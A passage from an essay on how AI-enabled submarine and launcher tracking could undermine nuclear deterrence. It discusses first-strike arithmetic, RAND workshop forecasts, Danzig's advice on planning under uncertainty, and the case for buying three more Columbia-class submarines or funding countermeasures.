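Pimpale's own figures support a smaller saving. At the two launch companies he examines, research, development and overheads make up 49% to 69% of spending. If AI did all of that work for nothing, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. To cut costs tenfold, AI would also have to remove most of the cost of manufacturing and purchased parts. One reason he gives for thinking it could is that some satellite instruments sell for over $100,000 but contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of components. It is unclear whether the same is true of most parts.

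His missile-defence example needs an even larger saving. He starts with a $1 million missile and a $10 million interceptor, then supposes that the interceptor's cost falls a hundredfold, to $100,000. A tenfold cut would only make the interceptor as expensive as the missile, and the attacker could still add cheap decoys.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani reply that even a state with excellent tracking could hardly trust it enough to attack. Suppose a rival has six submarines at sea and 100 mobile launchers, and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each. If the chances are independent, the attacker would destroy all 106 only about 34% of the time. Even at 99.9% each, there would be about a one-in-ten chance that at least one survived, and a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads.

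The attacker also couldn't know that the figure was 99.9%. It can't rehearse an attack on every enemy submarine, and a decoy that fools its software once may fool it everywhere. Lalwani asks listeners to imagine telling a president that an AI system knows with certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons are. The president would have to risk the country's cities on a claim nobody could test.

This argument is convincing against a surprise attack in peacetime, but less so in a crisis. As Winter-Levy explains, American policy has long aimed to limit damage if a nuclear war happens, and on that view losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. Suppose a leader expects to lose two cities after striking first and twenty if the rival strikes first. If the leader counts only those cities, striking first looks better once they put the chance of a rival attack above 10%. Better tracking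 would reduce the expected loss from striking first, which would lower that threshold. The calculation ignores everyone killed in the other country. Its inputs would also be guesses, though frightened leaders have acted on guesses before.

The weaker side might also attack sooner if it expects AI to give its rival a sudden and decisive advantage, because waiting would then look more dangerous than fighting. Pruet and colleagues point out that it has little reason to attack sooner if AI's military benefits arrive gradually.

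Much therefore depends on whether defenders can adapt as fast as attackers improve, which they have sometimes failed to do. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was better at tracking Soviet submarines than most people realise, partly because the boats were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters near Greenland, Iceland and Britain. The Soviet Union was slow to respond, but the United States never came close to being able to destroy the whole Soviet force.

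### What RAND's workshops expected

Geist and Lohn based their paper on three workshops that RAND held in May and June 2017, with 16, 19 and 15 participants from AI research, nuclear policy and government. Geist and Lohn considered how AI might affect nuclear war by 2040, and about two-fifths of that period has now passed.

Most participants expected AI to keep improving, either steadily or in jumps, while remaining worse than people at some things. A few thought it might level off once existing methods matured. It has not levelled off, and AI in 2026 fits the majority's expectations well.

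Geist and Lohn also thought it reasonable to expect that by 2040 AI could advise leaders on at least some questions of escalation. Language models can already produce such advice, but nobody has shown that it would be reliable in a nuclear crisis. Geist and Lohn correctly expected that people would keep finding ways to fool AI systems, and users still get around the safeguards of leading models.

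The paper's most durable result depends little on forecasts of AI. RAND modelled an attack on a mobile launcher whose position the attacker knew perfectly at the moment of firing. The launcher can drive away while the missile is in flight, so the attacker must destroy the whole area it could have reached. With a ten-minute flight, destroying that area took three large submarine-launched warheads or five smaller ones. An attacker firing cruise missiles from nearby needed only one or two.

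On open ground, the area a mobile launcher could reach while a missile is in flight grows with the square of both the flight time and the launcher's speed, so halving the flight time cuts the area to a quarter. Better AI can find the launcher sooner, but the attacker still needs weapons that are based close by or can change course in flight. A defender can see nearby bases being built, which gives it some warning.

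In the last workshop, participants asked whether the United States should change its plans for new nuclear forces because of AI. They saw many vulnerabilities in the plans but no alternative that was obviously better. The government has kept to roughly the same plans since. The workshops' main fear was that AI would enable a state to track all of a major rival's launchers or submarines. Nothing public shows that this has happened, but it still could.

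### Arming against a capability that may never work

A capability can cause problems before it exists. Geist and Lohn argue that a tracking system only has to look effective to be dangerous, and that a system that nearly works may be worse than one that works.

Governments have wanted AI that can help target mobile missile launchers for decades. In the late 1980s an American research project tried to use the AI of the time to turn reconnaissance data into plans for bombing the Soviet Union's mobile launchers. The technology wasn't good enough, but the project showed Soviet planners what the United States was trying to do.

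In November 2015 Russian television showed a secret slide, probably on purpose. It described Status-6, now called Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone designed to carry a huge warhead across an ocean. Geist and Lohn interpret it, probably correctly, as a way for Russia to retaliate despite American missile defences and attacks on its other weapons. Many Western observers instead saw a new threat, a doomsday weapon.

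Russia's Sarmat missile may be a better example of the danger. Russia once planned to give up large silo missiles with several warheads and rely more on mobile launchers. According to Geist and Lohn, fear that the United States might learn to track those launchers helped change that plan. But silos are easy to target, so Russia has more reason to fire a silo missile before an incoming attack lands, which gives its leaders less time to check a warning. Russia also had other motives, and Geist and Lohn infer this one from debates among Russian military writers, not from government records.

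The United States is now creating similar doubts with its Golden Dome missile-defence programme, whose plans include interceptors in space. *Costs Soar in $1.45 Trillion Defense Request* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Pentagon asked for $17.9 billion for a special Golden Dome fund in its 2027 budget. Russian and Chinese planners can see that request long before anyone knows whether the interceptors will work. If the planners wait for proof, they may respond too late, so they have a reason to build more missiles now.

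### Planning without a reliable date

In *Driving in the Dark* (2011), Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, argues that military planners should assume their long-range forecasts will fail. He wants them to buy equipment that will still be useful when a forecast is wrong, though he does not tell them to stop forecasting.

He also writes that "temporal prediction is harder than substantive prediction", meaning that people can often foresee what will happen but not when. The AI record mostly supports him. Researchers in 2016 were right that AI would learn to write essays and fold laundry, but their dates for both were wrong by years. They were also poor at predicting which would come first, so a planner shouldn't rely on the predicted order of events either.

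Danzig recommends that governments shorten the time between choosing equipment and using it, so that they don't have to forecast as far ahead. He also recommends postponing any detail that doesn't have to be settled yet, which partly conflicts with the first recommendation. Roadside bombs caused at least half of American deaths in Iraq between mid-2005 and early 2008, but the Pentagon took more than two years to act on a request for vehicles that could withstand them. Danzig blames the delay on a system built for a slow, predictable Soviet rival and wants a second, faster system for emergencies.

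Danzig prefers adaptable equipment to equipment that is perfect for one job. The B-52 bomber is essentially a large flying box and has carried weapons that its designers never imagined. The F-22 fighter does one job superbly but would struggle with others. Danzig also wants the armed services to develop competing designs and to buy more things that they expect to replace soon.

That last suggestion doesn't suit the hull of a missile submarine. Each boat costs billions of dollars, takes about five years to deliver after the Navy buys it, and then serves for 42 years, so the buyer has to think 47 years ahead. For a decoy that took two years to develop and served for eight, the buyer would have to think only ten years ahead. The Navy can therefore keep the hull for decades and plan to replace the equipment it carries. Danzig cites a Pentagon advisory board that praised how the Navy already does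 this with submarines' acoustic equipment.

Planners can also test a choice against many futures instead of the most likely one. Danzig describes a RAND method in which software generates anywhere from hundreds to millions of scenarios. Analysts then look for a plan that does acceptably in most of them, even if it isn't the best in any. He warns that the method helps analysts compare plans but can't help them come up with a good one.

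A trigger is useful when nobody can agree on when a capability will arrive. Officials choose a measurement in advance and decide what they will do when it passes a certain level. To set the level, they need to know how long their response would take. Suppose patrols become unsafe once a single sensor can detect a submarine 16 miles away, and a countermeasure takes eight years to develop and install. The Navy must start work on it when detection range reaches four miles if the range doubles every four years, or one mile if it doubles every two.

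When technology moves faster, planners therefore need a much earlier trigger for the same response. A cautious planner would also allow for the possibility that a rival has better sensors than anyone else knows about. Officials would also have to make sure the measurement isn't quietly dropped, as OpenAI dropped its category for dangerously persuasive models.

### Should the Navy buy three more submarines?

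In April 2026 a Pentagon official told Congress that the Navy might buy three Columbia-class submarines beyond the planned twelve. Liang puts the cost of the twelve at $146.4 billion, or about $12.2 billion each, so three more would cost roughly $37 billion. If the Navy bought one each year after the twelfth, they would arrive between 2041 and 2043 and serve until about 2085.

Suppose a fleet of twelve boats has eight at sea and a fleet of fifteen has ten. The table shows the chance that at least one survives an attack, assuming each boat's fate is independent of the others'.

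| Rival's chance of destroying each boat | Eight at sea | Ten at sea |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| 70% | 94% | 97% |
| 90% | 57% | 65% |
| 99% | 8% | 10% |

The extra boats help most when rivals can find most submarines but not nearly all of them, and even then they don't help much. At a 90% chance of loss per boat, two more boats at sea raise the chance that one survives from 57% to 65%. Decoys or quieter operation that cut the loss rate from 90% to 70% would raise it to 94% without any new hulls. (The head of US Strategic Command wants more launchers at sea to increase capacity, which is a separate argument and might still justify the purchase.)

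Suppose the Navy could instead spend $10 billion on countermeasures now and decide in 2033 whether to buy the boats. It could still buy them right after the twelfth, although shipyards would prefer more notice.

| Choice in 2027 | Rivals can find most submarines by 2038 | Rivals can't do so before 2080 |
|---|---|---|
| Commit to three more boats | $37 billion buys little extra protection | $37 billion buys capacity that survival didn't require |
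| Change nothing | the fleet is exposed while engineers develop a response | no cost |
| Fund countermeasures and decide on boats in 2033 | some countermeasures are ready, and the $37 billion is still available | most of the $10 billion is wasted |

The third choice is the best of these in the early case and tolerable in the late case. If early arrival has a 10% chance and the countermeasures would work half the time, buying them would have a 5% chance of preventing the loss of the fleet's protection. At a price of $10 billion, they would be worth buying if that loss would cost more than $200 billion. Replacing twelve submarines at today's price would cost $146 billion, and most governments would pay far more than the remaining $54 billion to avoid years without a secure deterrent.

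A planner who thought early arrival had only a 1% chance would need to value the loss at $2 trillion. People can disagree about that, but they only have to decide whether the chance of early arrival is nearer to 10% or 1%. They no longer have to agree on when AGI will arrive or when undersea sensing will improve.

The Navy's existing hedges mostly address construction delays rather than better submarine detection. The first Columbia boat is about 17 months late, according to the Congressional Research Service, and the Navy plans to keep up to five Ohio-class boats in service longer to cover such delays. Those boats carry much older quieting technology, so they would be a poor hedge against better detection. Buying five new boats under a single contract lowers the price but makes those boats harder to change, so later boats are a better place to leave room for new equipment.

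### What hedging costs

Hedges compete with other uses of the same money and workers. The two American shipyards that build missile submarines also build attack submarines, and the Congressional Research Service warns that the Columbia programme could slow attack submarine construction. A navy that builds more missile submarines might have fewer attack submarines to protect them.

Some hedges also make accidents more likely. Winter-Levy points out that a launcher that drives faster is harder to hit but more likely to crash. A government that fears losing its communications could let junior officers launch weapons on their own authority. This would make its deterrent more likely to survive an attack, but it would also increase the chance of a launch that its leaders never ordered.

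A rival may not be able to tell a hedge from preparation for an attack. To test whether its own submarines can still hide, the US Navy has to become very good at finding submarines. Russia and China would have good reason to fear the sensors and software it uses. Announcing the results wouldn't help much, since they would be alarmed to hear that the Navy had found its submarines and might not believe a report that it hadn't.

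Quieter machinery, decoys and better-protected communications help a state's own weapons survive without threatening anyone else's. They are therefore less provocative than interceptors and additional accurate missiles, even when a government buys those weapons out of fear. If both sides respond to each other's hedges, each could spend tens of billions of dollars and end up no safer.

Agreements could limit some of this. Geist and Lohn suggest that states make a verifiable promise not to base weapons suited to attacking a rival's mobile launchers within a certain distance of them. Pimpale suggests limits on satellites, interceptors or computing power for military research, but doubts that a country with a clear lead would accept them. Both sides have more reason to agree before either knows who will lead, but the danger is also easiest to dismiss then.
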